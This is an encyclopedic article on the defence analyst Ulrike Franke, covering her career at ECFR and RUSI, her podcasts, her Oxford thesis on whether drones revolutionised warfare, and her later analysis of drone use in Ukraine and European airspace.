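# Ulrike Franke: career and work on drones, military AI and European defence

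## Education, research posts and media work

Ulrike Franke, who has also published as Ulrike Esther Franke, is a German analyst of defence policy and military technology. She works from Paris and writes mostly about German and European security, the future of warfare, and the effect of drones and artificial intelligence (AI) on both. She has spent most of her career at think tanks, chiefly the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR).

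A drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft with no pilot on board. A person flies it remotely, or its own software flies it. Drones range from the Black Hornet, a reconnaissance drone that fits in the palm of a hand, to the American Reaper, which is as large as a small aeroplane and can carry missiles. Hobby quadcopters are drones too, and armies now also fly them.

A think tank studies public policy and tries to get its findings to the people who decide it. Its researchers write for ministers, officials, members of parliament and journalists more than for other scholars, and their papers usually end in recommendations. ECFR is not an EU body, despite its name. The World Economic Forum's *European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR)* describes a core of researchers, offices in seven European capitals and a council of prominent Europeans, all working towards a "coherent and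 effective European values-based foreign policy". ECFR therefore promotes a cause as well as doing research, and Franke's papers there are part of a debate about what Europe should do.

### Studies and first research posts

Franke took her BA at Sciences Po Paris, a French social sciences university. She then earned a double master's degree, in international affairs and international security from Sciences Po and in international affairs and governance from the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. *Ulrike Franke*, a biography on the website of Panthéon-Sorbonne's strategy chair, lists the double degree as summa cum laude but gives no years. Lofthouse (2025), in *War of the Drones*, an article for Oxford alumni, identifies her as "New College, 2012", which by Oxford custom gives her college and year of entry. She completed her DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) in International Relations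 in 2018, with a thesis on how Western armed forces use drones.

She began publishing before she finished the degree. The first item on Panthéon-Sorbonne's list of her publications is an article in the journal *Comparative Strategy* on Germany's "(non-) Revolution in Military Affairs". A revolution in military affairs is the idea that new technology, combined with new doctrine and organisation, can fundamentally change how wars are fought. In 2013 she wrote a chapter on the five most common ways the media misrepresented drones, for a report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The University of Oxford's *Ulrike Franke publishes new analysis on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* describes the chapter as an attempt to correct false impressions of a fairly new phenomenon.

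At least three of Franke's pieces from 2013 and 2014 are about Germany's long hesitation over buying armed drones. One is titled "Armed Drones? Jein!", using a German word that means "yes and no". This early work appeared in academic journals and in outlets for practitioners, such as the website *War on the Rocks* and the US Army War College's quarterly *Parameters*. She wrote in both German and English from the start.

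Franke's first research post was a part-time assistantship at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. She then joined the research team of Ben Emmerson, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, who was examining the use of drones against suspected terrorists. A special rapporteur is an independent expert appointed by the UN Human Rights Council to investigate a subject and report on it. Special rapporteurs cannot make a government hand over evidence, which greatly affected what Emmerson could conclude.

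Emmerson's March 2014 report examined 30 strikes in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Gaza between 2006 and 2013. Each appeared to have caused civilian casualties, and the suspected attackers were the United States, Israel and the United Kingdom. UNA-UK's *UN expert calls for greater transparency in drone operations* highlights two of the strikes. One, at Chenagai in Pakistan in 2006, allegedly killed 69 children. The other, on a police station in Yemen's Abyan province in July 2011, killed up to 50 people, perhaps 30 of them civilians. Emmerson also published the locations of the strikes on an interactive website.

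Emmerson took no position on whether any of the 30 had broken the law of armed conflict or human rights law. The evidence that could settle the matter, he wrote, "remains in the exclusive possession of the alleged perpetrator states". The United States and Britain rarely published details of their armed drone operations at the time, and Israel had never officially acknowledged using armed drones. He did assert that where civilians appear to have died, the responsible state has a duty to hold a prompt, independent and impartial inquiry and publish a detailed account of the results.

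The report also set out points on which the law was unclear, at least for lethal strikes in covert operations: when self-defence justifies a strike, what precautions the attacker must take, how it must distinguish fighters from civilians, and how much civilian harm is proportionate. Emmerson saw an urgent need for states to agree on answers and wanted the Human Rights Council to take the work further. The summary by UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, is sympathetic because the charity endorsed his call for transparency, but it is clear about what he left undecided.

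The European Parliament took up the subject in the same weeks. On 27 February 2014 it voted 534 to 49 for a motion that expressed "grave concern" over armed drones used outside the international legal framework and asked the EU to develop a common position. Franke's part in Emmerson's inquiry is hard to establish. The Panthéon-Sorbonne biography places her on his team but gives no dates or tasks, so it does not justify crediting any particular finding to her.

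### From research assistant to senior fellow

Franke joined ECFR in 2015 as a part-time research assistant to the director while she finished her doctorate, according to Schlegel's April 2018 interview *Rising drone capabilities of non-state actors*, which ends with a biographical note. She and the director, Mark Leonard, published a survey of economic coercion in a World Economic Forum white paper in 2016. By the time of the interview she was a policy fellow in ECFR's New European Security Initiative, where she covered German foreign and defence policy and emerging military technology.

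Franke became a senior policy fellow between October 2019 and September 2021. *Ulrike Franke* (2019), a speaker page that the Estonian International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) updated on 7 October 2019, still lists her as a policy fellow. UK Parliament's list of witnesses shows that she was a senior policy fellow when she gave oral evidence to a committee in London on 9 September 2021. The earlier date is less certain, since conference organisers do not always hear about promotions.

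She also led ECFR's Technology and European Power initiative, according to Panthéon-Sorbonne and the World Economic Forum's *Ulrike Franke*. Their wording is almost identical, so they probably reproduce the same biography, and neither gives a date for the appointment. ECFR's profile of her did not mention the role in April 2026.

A policy fellow does research without a university's teaching load and typically writes policy briefs, which set out a problem and recommend what governments should do about it. Policy fellows also write commentaries, which are short articles on current events. The commentaries ECFR lists for Franke cover topics including Germany's first national security strategy, Switzerland's rethinking of neutrality and Europe's role in Afghanistan. One of her papers used polls and interviews to study how German millennials think about foreign policy, and found them surprisingly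 conservative and attached to the status quo.

The collective work on Franke's profile includes the EU Coalition Explorer, which draws on the views of more than 800 people who work on European policy. It also includes a tracker of solidarity between European countries during the coronavirus pandemic and a collection that Franke edited with Manuel Lafont Rapnouil and Susi Dennison. The rest of the profile lists panels, workshops, an Oxford-style debate in Germany, and regular appearances on Leonard's podcast, including one from the 2026 Munich Security Conference. Franke appeared again as a witness before the UK Parliament on 19 March 2024.

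Her position changed in 2026. In April, ECFR still listed her as a senior policy fellow in its Paris office. Tech Europe's *Ulrike Franke* gives her the same title for a panel on 1 June, where she, Oleksandr Kamyshin of the Ukrainian president's office and Michael Schoellhorn of Airbus Defence and Space discussed whether Europe was ready for a war economy. By November, RUSI's *Dr Ulrike Franke* listed her as a senior associate fellow at both ECFR and RUSI, where she belonged to the Military Sciences research group.

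The change at ECFR therefore most likely fell between June and November 2026. In an interview of 9 July, *Zunehmende Drohnensichtungen*, the Swiss public broadcaster SRF introduces her as a security and defence expert at ECFR, which fits either title and so doesn't narrow the dates. Think tanks commonly use "associate fellow" for an outside expert who contributes but isn't on the regular staff. RUSI doesn't state the terms of either post, or give a date or reason for the move.

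Franke has held two other affiliations for longer. She teaches at Sciences Po Paris, where she once studied, and is a policy affiliate of GovAI, an organisation that researches how societies should govern artificial intelligence. Her connection with GovAI dates from when it was still a project at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The connection seems light, since GovAI's page *Ulrike Franke* lists her as an affiliate but has no publications under her name, and ECFR published her papers on AI.

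### Podcasts and broadcasting

In Germany, Franke is probably easiest to come across as one of the four hosts of *Sicherheitshalber*, a podcast on security and defence. The title is a pun, since the word means "to be on the safe side" and contains *Sicherheit*, the German for security. Her co-hosts are Carlo Masala and Frank Sauer, both of the Bundeswehr University in Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces, and Thomas Wiegold, a journalist who runs the defence blog *Augen geradeaus!*. In the podcast's description on Audible, the hosts argue that Germany can no longer rely on others for its security without reservation. They say the German debate on the subject still leaves much to be desired, and cheerfully present the podcast as the remedy.

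The podcast *Sicherheitshalber* started around 2018. Rephonic's directory entry for *Sicherheitshalber*, from around the turn of 2026, puts the launch seven years earlier. Podcast directories are not the best evidence, but this one is consistent with a firmer date, 17 May 2019, when Sicherheitshalber (2019) published a special episode that the same four people had recorded at the Aspen Cyber Security Forum in Berlin.

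The format has barely changed since. An episode covers two topics, often with a guest for one of them, and closes with the *Sicherheitshinweis* ("safety notice"), in which each host points to one recent development. Sicherheitshalber's *Folge 36 Unterseekabel* (2020) is typical. Marc Helmus, a specialist in optical communications, explained how companies lay undersea cables and how someone might attack them, and the discussion turned to whether the cables were as vulnerable as people feared. The second half dealt with Germany's new interest in the Indo-Pacific. For her safety notice, Franke chose a British bill on legal proceedings against soldiers who had served overseas. The hosts publish a reading list with each episode, and this one included government guidelines, newspaper reports and research papers.

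New episodes appear about once a month, and those from early 2026 last nearly two hours. The subjects extend well beyond Franke's specialism. In March 2026, prompted by the war against Iran, the four discussed whether forcible regime change had ever worked, and then asked the political scientist Andreas Fulda what would happen if China attacked Taiwan. Listeners fund the podcast at least partly, through a Patreon page, a donation account and a shop that sells T-shirts. The four recorded the 100th regular episode in front of an audience at the Fabrik in Hamburg, and a clip of it that Franke (2025) shared on Bluesky dates from 6 November 2025.

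Her French podcast is *Le casque et la plume* ("the helmet and the pen"), a programme of the defence podcast *Le Collimateur*. The name plays on *Le Masque et la Plume*, a long-running arts programme on French public radio. *Drones in Ukraine and beyond* (2024), the University of Oxford's notice for a talk she gave at All Souls College, lists her as a co-host, while ECFR and RUSI describe her as a member of the team.

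She commented on drones for British broadcasters early on. One example was BBC Radio 4's *The Long View*, which compared modern drones with the "robo-planes" of the 1940s. According to the University of Oxford's *Ulrike Franke interviewed on BBC about the role of drones*, she said the advantage of drones over piloted aircraft was endurance. Some can stay in the air for up to 48 hours, which gives their operators more time to make sure, one hopes, that they have the right target.

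She made a similar case in a later Sky News debate and thought that Britain's use of drones in Iraq and Syria made sense. But she mainly criticised the British government for carrying out a drone strike in Syria in August 2015 without parliamentary approval, which she saw as a problem of democratic accountability, according to the University of Oxford's *Ulrike Franke appears on Sky News debate about drones and national security*. Public argument about drones in those years often failed to distinguish between the technology and the way a government used it.

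German broadcasters tend to ask her about defence policy in general. ECFR's *Ulrike Franke's analysis on the current state of counter-drone technology*, a page that also collects her older media mentions, lists the television channel ZDF, the radio station Deutschlandfunk Kultur and journalist Gabor Steingart's podcast. In April 2024 she appeared on the German government's podcast, *Aus Regierungskreisen* (Bundesregierung, 2024), for NATO's 75th anniversary. She and the other guest, Siemtje Möller, then parliamentary state secretary at the defence ministry, discussed how the alliance works and where it is heading.

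Franke also continues to work in English. In June 2026 she spoke to the presenter François Picard about the end of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), the fighter aircraft project of France, Germany and Spain. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *End of FCAS ‘flagship project’ marks setback for Franco-German cooperation* summarises the interview.

Franke posts on X as @RikeFranke, using the short form of her first name that her co-hosts also use. On Bluesky she shares links to her own appearances and other people's news about military technology. In November 2025 she shared her comments on the regional television programme *WDR Aktuelle Stunde* about a new law that lets the German armed forces help local police intercept drones. She called the law "Not the solution, but a step in the right direction".

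## The Oxford thesis: have drones revolutionised war?

In her doctoral thesis, *The unmanned revolution*, Franke (2018) asked whether drones are a revolutionary weapon. She attributed many people's belief that they are to the rapid spread of drones, their association with science fiction and the secrecy around their use. She also asked whether calling drones "revolutionary" had changed how armed forces bought and used them.

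### A test for a revolution

Her framework comes from the idea of a revolution in military affairs, which was fashionable among American strategists from the end of the Cold War to the early 2000s. The stock example of combining new technology with new doctrine and organisation is the German army of 1940. France and Britain had tanks, aircraft and radios too, but Germany had built fast armoured divisions around them.

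Franke made the concept testable by dividing change into five kinds and looking for each in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. The examples below come from a later paper she wrote with Sophie Scheidt of the German Institute for Defence and Strategic Studies, a military think tank (Franke and Scheidt 2020, in *Zur aktuellen Drohnendebatte*). Some would fit more than one row.

| Kind of change | What it concerns | Example |
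|---|---|---|
| Operational | How forces carry out missions | In the later years in Afghanistan, no German patrol left camp without a Heron 1 surveillance drone accompanying it |
| Doctrinal | The principles by which forces fight | Britain followed a zero-civilian-casualty policy for drone strikes in Afghanistan |
| Strategic | When and where a state uses force | The United States killed suspects with drones in countries with which it was not at war |
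| Organisational | Who does which job, and where | Crews at home fly a drone that colleagues near the war zone launch, land and service |
| Social and societal | How soldiers and the public experience war | A pilot far from danger watches one person for a long time and may then have to kill him |

The social category stretches the original concept. Historians usually use "military revolution" for a larger change in warfare, one that remakes society as well as the armed forces. Because Franke included the social category, drones could meet her criteria for a revolution without changing who wins wars.

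### Three countries

The thesis compares the United States, Britain and Germany. The United States, the heaviest user of armed drones, armed its Predators in 2001. Britain bought armed American Reapers and relied largely on American infrastructure to fly them from home. Germany flew only unarmed surveillance drones and controlled all of them from the country where its troops were deployed.

The scale differed just as much. Predators, Reapers and Herons are medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, large aircraft that can fly for a day or more. In *The Five Most Common Media Misrepresentations of UAVs*, Franke (2013) counted fewer than 500 of them in the American armed forces, five in Britain and three in Germany.

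For Germany, Franke could draw on interviews with military personnel and political officials. She used them in *A Revolution in Warfare?*, a conference paper from her time at Oxford, to study small German drones in Afghanistan. She wanted to know whether a drone that only helps a patrol see over the next wall could still influence strategy.

The thesis also compares strikes that the other two countries carried out under different political instructions, a comparison Franke and Scheidt cite. British strikes in Afghanistan killed far fewer civilians per mission than American strikes in Pakistan, and they attribute this to British policy. The campaigns also differed in that one was part of an open military operation and the other was covert, and estimates of the dead in Pakistan vary widely. Even so, the comparison supports a point Franke has made since she was a student, that the harm a drone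 does depends heavily on the orders its crew receives.

She considered the thesis most useful as a reference work on Germany and Britain. Most writing on drones at the time was about the United States.

### How combatants experience war

Franke concluded that the most fundamental change was social, and "possibly revolutionary", because drones had changed what war is like for the people who fight it.

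In Franke's paper with Scheidt, a German air force pilot who had flown both drones and Tornado jets compared the two. In the Tornado, he had three seconds to identify a target before he dropped the bomb. After ten minutes of following a man with a drone, he had a feeling for him and could see that the man had a wife and children. Early American studies found high stress among drone crews, and perhaps more post-traumatic stress than among pilots who fly over the battlefield. Franke and Scheidt call the situation historically new because the crew is physically safe, yet more psychologically involved in the fighting than many soldiers in the war zone.

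Critics had predicted that drone crews would develop a "PlayStation mentality", in which distance makes killing easy. Franke and Scheidt found no solid evidence for this. They note that British crews in Afghanistan fired on only 7 per cent of their flights, although the rules and the type of mission probably explain that figure as much as the crews' state of mind does. Pilots' own accounts are mixed. Brandon Bryant, a former American drone pilot, said the work had left him feeling distant from humanity. Franke and Scheidt thought the data too limited for a final judgement.

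The finding also applies to only a small part of any armed force, the crews who fly large drones from their own country. The change was deep for them, but most drones are small, and soldiers near the fighting control them, as Franke had pointed out in 2013. In 2020 only the United States, Britain and to some extent China could fly large drones from their own territory.

### Did the debate hold Germany back?

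Franke's other main finding is that describing drones as "revolutionary" had little effect in the United States and Britain, where the idea was less common. In Germany it had a large effect, but "in the opposite way than initially expected". The intense debate there held back both the purchase of drones and thinking about doctrine.

Germany adopted drones early. It procured the CL-89 reconnaissance drone in 1969, according to Behörden Spiegel (2025), and the army put it into service in 1972. The debate about armed drones began in 2012, when the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, publicly supported buying them, arguing that they would protect soldiers. An armed drone can accompany a patrol for up to 30 hours and join a firefight at once, with a smaller weapon than the 250-kilogram bomb that jets usually carry. American armed drones had already helped German troops in Afghanistan at least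 twice.

By then, however, Germans associated armed drones with the CIA's killings in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. In *Red Herring & Black Swan*, a column published two weeks after she deposited the thesis, Franke (2018) complained that Germany preferred to discuss other countries' drones. She accepted that some American strikes were illegal and that Germans had reason to care. But politicians spent years arguing about a practice the German government had no plans to copy, and put off deciding what their own forces needed. That delay also gave the forces little reason to write doctrine for a weapon they might never get.

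Money is the weakest of the other possible explanations for the delay, at least for the later years. In 2018 the governing parties agreed to lease the Heron TP, an Israeli drone that can carry weapons, and held back only the weapons. So Germany was willing to pay for the aircraft.

Politicians had many legal questions to debate, but no rule forbade the purchase. The 2018 coalition agreement made arming the drones conditional on a detailed legal and ethical assessment, though Franke and Scheidt argue that the main rules already existed. The Bundestag has to approve every armed deployment abroad, including the deployment of armed drones, wherever the pilot sits.

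History is much harder to separate from Franke's explanation. ELNET Deutschland (2026) connects the long argument over arming the Heron TP with Germany's tradition of strategic restraint. That tradition may be why American strikes provoked such a strong reaction in Germany. If so, the debate expressed an older reluctance, and Germany might have delayed arming the drone even without the debate.

Some of the evidence for this comes from Franke herself. Her first journal article, summarised in Oxford DPIR's *Ulrike Franke publishes article on Germanys armed forces*, examined why Germany had not followed the American revolution in military affairs. Besides drones, the technologies included information systems and precision-guided munitions, which Germans never argued about as they did about drones. Germany had also abandoned two armed drones of its own before the public debate. It dropped one,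 designed to attack radar stations, when the Cold War ended, and the other, an anti-tank weapon called Taifun, in 2006.

Three countries are too few to settle the matter, because Germany and Britain differed in their histories as well as their debates. Evidence from other countries doesn't help much. By 2020 France had armed drones, while Italy, after years of planning, had still not armed its Reapers.

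The opponents may have been right. GPPi's *Germany should not purchase drones, argues researcher* (2014) reports Mirko Hohmann's argument that armed drones did not suit German operations and could make German soldiers less safe by changing how people saw them. He wanted Germany to work for arms control instead. Anyone who agreed with him would think the debate had prevented a mistake rather than "hindered" anything.

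Franke's explanation works best for 2012 to 2021, when the aircraft, the military's request and the money were more or less in place but a political decision was missing. It is a much weaker explanation of why the German armed forces modernised slowly in general.

### From refusal to mass orders

Germany came close to approving armed drones in 2020, after eight years of debate. In May the defence ministry held a public discussion with members of every party in the Bundestag. Just before Christmas, however, the Social Democrats (SPD), Angela Merkel's coalition partner, blocked the plan. The notes to AICGS's *The Zeitgeist*, a podcast on which Franke discussed the refusal, say the party wanted further deliberation. *Why Germany's Soldiers Are Denied Armed Drones* (Dempsey 2021), a sharply critical commentary, quotes the defence minister, Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, as calling it "a bitter day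 for our Bundeswehr". The SPD's defence spokesperson resigned in protest.

A year later the SPD changed course. The coalition it formed with the Greens and the Free Democrats in December 2021 agreed to equip the armed forces with armed drones (Balbon 2022, *Beyond Agent vs. Instrument*), on the condition that they be used only to protect German soldiers (*Germany to operate armed UAVs*). Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came eleven weeks later, so it cannot explain the decision.

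It probably explains what followed. In February 2026, taz reported that the German companies Helsing and Stark had won an order worth billions for one-way attack drones, which fly into their target and explode. The newspaper later noted that the two start-ups' drones were still unproven. Developments Today's *A Reluctant Power Embraces Drone Warfare* counts three manufacturers and says the contracts could eventually reach billions. Taifun, which Germany gave up in 2006, was the same general type of weapon and would also have crashed into its target.

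### The case against a drone revolution

Four years after the thesis, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) published an article with nearly the opposite title, *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. Their argument starts in the 1960s, when sensors and missiles improved so much that any aircraft the enemy could find was likely to be lost. Since then, air forces and air defences have each had to find the other without revealing themselves. A radar, for example, searches the sky by sending out signals, which reveal its position.

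Calcara and colleagues argue that drones are part of this contest and have not ended it. They tested the common claims that drones favour the attacker, help weak states catch up with strong ones, and make close combat unnecessary. They studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, where drones had supposedly shown what they could do, and found no support for any of the claims.

Nagorno-Karabakh is the most telling case because many commentators credited drones with Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in 2020. Azerbaijan was richer and had extensive Turkish help. It used decoys to expose Armenian air defences and sent special forces behind the lines to mark targets with lasers. Armenia, the weaker side, had only a modest drone fleet and turned to ballistic missiles as a last resort. In the battle for the city of Shusha, fog kept Azerbaijan's drones from attacking armoured vehicles.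 About 400 Azerbaijani soldiers, who had marched for five days through forests and ravines, fought the defenders in the streets.

Franke could readily accept most of this. She and Scheidt wrote in 2020 that drones cannot occupy territory or fight other aircraft, and that air defences can shoot them down. She disagrees with Calcara and colleagues about what counts as a revolution. They looked for a change in how battles go and who wins them, while Franke also counted a change in how fighting affects the people involved, which they did not examine.

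The wars also differed. The three countries in the thesis had mostly used drones against insurgents who could not shoot back at them, so her cases offer little evidence about a war between well-equipped armies. Calcara and colleagues covered only large drones of the current generation and left out strategy. Their argument is stronger if "revolution in warfare" has its ordinary meaning. Franke's finding is important, but the qualifier "possibly" was justified.

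*The drone revolution?*, a later journal article, argues that the effect of drones depends largely on the social and political setting, a view that fits the German case rather well. Sceptics have also applied their argument to the war in Ukraine. A 2026 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, argued that drones there had added tactical abilities without influencing strategic outcomes.

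### The RUSI chapter and the McCain award

Franke had been working on the public image of drones since early in her doctorate. For her 2013 RUSI chapter she screened news media in major European countries and picked out five false impressions:

1. *Most drones are large, Predator-type aircraft that pilots fly from far away.* She estimated that there were about a thousand MALE drones in the world, against tens of thousands of smaller ones.
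2. *Most drones are armed.* Only the United States, Britain and Israel were known to have armed drones.
3. *Drones are mainly for targeted killing.* The CIA had 30 to 35 drones, less than 1 per cent of the world's total.
4. *Only the United States, Israel and a few European countries have drones.* About seventy countries did.
5. *Drones are purely military.* Police forces, oil companies and conservationists used them too, but only about a tenth of the reports on major European newspaper websites touched on civilian use.

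The figures are useful, but counting aircraft can mislead, because one Reaper over Pakistan mattered more to the people below and to international law than hundreds of hand-launched camera drones. Franke conceded that her comparison put the CIA's campaign in perspective only statistically. Still, the chapter contains the beginnings of her argument about Germany, which is that people who know drones only from the CIA's strikes will judge every proposal to buy drones by them.

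The thesis won one of the first two John McCain Dissertation Awards in 2019. The Munich Security Conference, three Munich academic institutions and the McCain Institute give the award for outstanding doctoral work in political science, especially on transatlantic relations. The Munich Security Conference's *Abigail Post and Ulrike Franke receive John McCain Dissertation Award* (2019) describes Franke's thesis as a comparative assessment "highlighting country-specific changes and differences" in the use of drones, and lists the prize money as up to 20,000 euros.

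Guests at the ceremony in the Bavarian parliament included McCain's widow Cindy, American vice-president Mike Pence and Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister. Her ministry was still waiting for permission to arm the Heron TP.

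## Drones after the thesis: Ukraine and European airspace

When Franke finished her thesis in 2018, the best-known drones were still expensive aircraft that a few states flew against insurgents. Most of her later work on drones is about what happens when almost anyone can get one.

### The 2018 forecast and the Leipzig attack

In the April 2018 interview, Franke told Schlegel that a terrorist drone attack in the West was "very likely" and "a question of when, not if."

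Franke was speaking of non-state groups, which have no air forces. Drones let them watch the battlefield and attack from above, which most had never been able to do. Islamic State had used shop-bought drones for propaganda, then for reconnaissance and finally in combat with explosives attached. Other groups built their own, and Iran had supplied Hezbollah with drones for more than a decade. Franke expected these uses to spread beyond the battlefields of Iraq and Syria. She saw an attack on an airliner and the assassination of a leading politician as the gravest dangers, but thought it more likely that a terrorist would put a bomb on a drone instead of in a backpack. She said this might do no more damage but would frighten people more.

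On 4 August 2026 a drone carrying explosives came down at Leipzig/Halle airport, a hub for supplies to Ukraine and for NATO airlifts. Höller (2026) reports in *German government blames Russia for Leipzig airport drone attack with explosives* that it fell near a Ukrainian cargo plane that carried munitions and failed to explode, and that police had to defuse it. According to FPRI's *Drone Defense and Deterrence Questions in Germany* (2026), however, the drone hit the parked Antonov, and a second drone collided with another cargo aircraft, which had to make an emergency landing.

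The German government blamed Russia on 1 September and announced that it would close the Russian consulate general in Bonn. Vladimir Putin accused Berlin of falsifying the evidence. According to Euronews' *Drone attack on Leipzig* (2026), by mid-September the investigation had turned to two suspects, one reportedly linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

Franke was right about the method and nearly right about the target. But if the German government is correct, the attacker was a state, which she had not predicted. Her main advice in 2018 was to keep military-grade drones away from non-state groups, which does nothing against a government with its own drones and agents. Her forecast of "when, not if" had no deadline, so no event could have proved it wrong. Her description of the most likely attack, an ordinary bomb on a drone, was more informative.

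### Ukraine in 2023: the case for quantity

Both sides flew drones in huge numbers after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but Franke was wary of the label "first drone war". In an August 2023 article for ECFR, she pointed out that armed forces had used drones in Vietnam, Kosovo and Nagorno-Karabakh, though she called Ukraine "a step change" because of the number of drones involved. RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month. Many, perhaps most, of the drones Ukrainian forces flew were civilian models.

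ECFR's 2023 study of emerging technologies in the war, which Franke co-wrote, explains why cheap drones were worth using even if they were lost. A small quadcopter from the Chinese manufacturer DJI cost up to about €2,000, and a single artillery shell could cost more than twice that, so a drone paid for itself if it helped the gunners hit their target with fewer shells.

The paper concluded that "quantity still matters" and recommended that European forces buy more drones that are cheap enough to lose. The German armed forces had six types of drone at the time and fewer than 100 of each. The paper also stressed that technologies work only when forces combine them well. Ukrainian troops, for example, used American HIMARS rockets to destroy Russian radars and command posts, then sent Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones through the gaps in the air defences.

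Franke's August article also predicted that Ukraine would become a serious player in the drone industry once the war ended. In *Ukraine is now a drone superpower*, Dickinson (2026) ranks the country among the world leaders in drone warfare, after its naval drones sank a Russian warship in the Mediterranean. This only partly supports Franke's prediction, which concerned exports as well as fighting.

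### Four lessons for the West

The 2023 paper reported a Ukrainian plan for about 200,000 combat drones in a year. By 2025, drone numbers had passed that figure. In ECFR's *Drones in Ukraine*, Franke writes that in October 2024 Ukraine could produce up to four million drones of all kinds a year, and that Russia was reportedly keeping pace. She draws four lessons for Western governments and armed forces.

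Franke begins by warning that future wars may not resemble this one. The fighting in Ukraine is on land, air defences kept crewed aircraft away for long periods, and drones partly made up for a shortage of artillery ammunition. Anti-tank weapons usually work better against tanks than first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera, but Ukrainian troops often had only drones. In a war at sea, distance and weather could rule out small civilian models. Ukraine might therefore be a "peak moment" for drones, and she thinks it could be dangerous to conclude that small, cheap ones have beaten large, sophisticated ones. In Forces News' *Drone wars are here*, she said more bluntly that Ukraine was "already the last war".

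Her second lesson is to scale up production and adapt quickly. The Bayraktar TB2 was so important in the first weeks of the invasion that a Ukrainian soldier wrote a popular song about it. By 2024 it hardly mattered, largely because of Russian air defences. Franke adds that if European countries had bought 100,000 quadcopters in 2023, which "seemed sensible at the time", most would now probably be useless. She wants manufacturers to build drones from interchangeable parts and to be ready to change them.

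This revises her earlier advice. The 2023 paper had also called for plans to expand production, but its most concrete recommendation was to buy more drones. Two years later, she still wanted large numbers of drones, but in the form of factory capacity rather than stockpiles.

The third lesson concerns China. DJI made two-thirds of the world's consumer drones by 2016, after low Chinese prices drove Western competitors out of the market. Chinese companies also make most of the components, including the motors and video transmitters in drones that Ukraine assembles itself. Ukrainians have complained of defective parts and suspected sabotage, and Chinese export restrictions were already affecting them. Kyiv has started to make more components at home, but this will take a long time. Franke had already raised the issue by around 2019, when ECFR's list of her media appearances included a comment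 on how little Europeans debated buying Chinese drones. She worries about a future war in which China openly supports the other side and stops deliveries.

Finally, drones have brought civilians into the war. Volunteers began adapting them after Russia's first attack in 2014. One group, Aerorozvidka, developed its own eight-rotor drone, the R18, and in 2022 its operators helped special forces ambush the Russian column heading for Kyiv. People abroad also donated money for drones. According to the 2023 paper, Ukrainian soldiers said that at one point so many people were trying to buy TB2s that supply became a problem. The manufacturer, Baykar, more than once gave Ukraine the aircraft for free and suggested that donors send their money to humanitarian organisations.

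Franke welcomes this civilian involvement but warns that it could polarise societies, give opponents something to exploit, or put pressure on governments that makes diplomacy harder. The evidence that civilians are involved is strong. The dangers are plausible, but she gives no example from Ukraine of any of them happening.

### A revolution in manufacturing

Franke put these ideas together in a lecture at All Souls College, Oxford, which Lofthouse reported in January 2025. Russia is thought to have started the invasion with about 2,000 drones, and Ukraine also had very few. By the time of the lecture, Ukraine was making and buying more than two million a year, of over seventy types. Most attacks fail, and she said there might be a dozen to fifty failures for every video of a drone hitting a Russian tank.

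Franke looks to manufacturing for the revolution partly because drones are so cheap, and their parts so ordinary, that both sides can build them. She estimated that a new technique gives one side an advantage for days, "at most weeks", before the enemy copies a captured drone or finds a defence. A drone bought for a future war will therefore probably be out of date when the war starts, and she saw "no point in 'stocking' a drone force". The ability to redesign a drone and produce the new version in quantity is of more lasting use, and it requires engineers, factories, a secure supply of parts and officials who can change an order quickly. This makes a strong civilian electronics industry a military asset, and Europe has let much of its own move to Asia.

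Fibre-optic drones show how briefly a new type of drone can give one side an advantage. The pilot controls them through a thin cable that unwinds behind the drone, so there is no radio signal to jam. According to a May 2025 study republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), Russia introduced them to get around Ukrainian jamming, and Ukraine soon copied and improved them. The study concludes that drones are "an evolution, not a revolution", because a revolutionary weapon would give one side a lasting lead. Franke would accept these facts, but she doesn't look for the revolution in the weapon itself.

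In her thesis, Franke instead found the deepest change in what war is like for drone crews. The two answers are compatible because they come from different wars. The thesis dealt mostly with campaigns against insurgents, whereas troops in Ukraine lose drones by the thousand. Manufacturing is still a new element, with no category in the thesis, where "organisational change" is the closest fit.

The new answer is persuasive as advice on what to buy, but less secure as a claim about revolution, since industrial output also helped decide both world wars. The pace at which the product changes seems new, but quick adaptation has not brought either side victory. Franke calls it a necessity "to avoid defeat", and in the lecture she compared the war to the Western Front, because thousands of drones monitor the battlefield and make surprise almost impossible.

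### Autonomy, swarms and slow armed forces

Franke said at All Souls that autonomy was the theme for 2025. After a certain point, an autonomous drone can complete its mission without a signal from its operator, which makes jamming much less useful. She was more sceptical about swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another. She said they look impressive on social media but had not yet worked in any military application, despite many boasts.

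Autonomy has advanced since then, mostly in narrow tasks. The French think tank Ifri concluded in 2026 that artificial intelligence in the war mainly helps drones to navigate, track a target and steer through the last part of an attack when jamming cuts the link. Humans still decide whether to kill, but CEPA, an American think tank, describes growing experiments with automated weapons in Ukraine, including zones set aside for their use. This is roughly the development Franke expected, though it doesn't support the idea of a war fought by machines alone. She rejected that idea in 2023, telling an interviewer that she did not believe in "bloodless wars", according to ECFR's collection of her quotes.

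Kunertova (2025) agreed with Franke about swarms, writing in *Embracing Drone Diversity* that small improvements to simple drones had been crucial in Ukraine and "futuristic swarms" had not. The paper appeared in April 2025, only three months after the report of the lecture, so it is weak evidence about swarms at the end of 2026. Franke's doubts were sound when she voiced them, but they need frequent checking because the technology changes within weeks.

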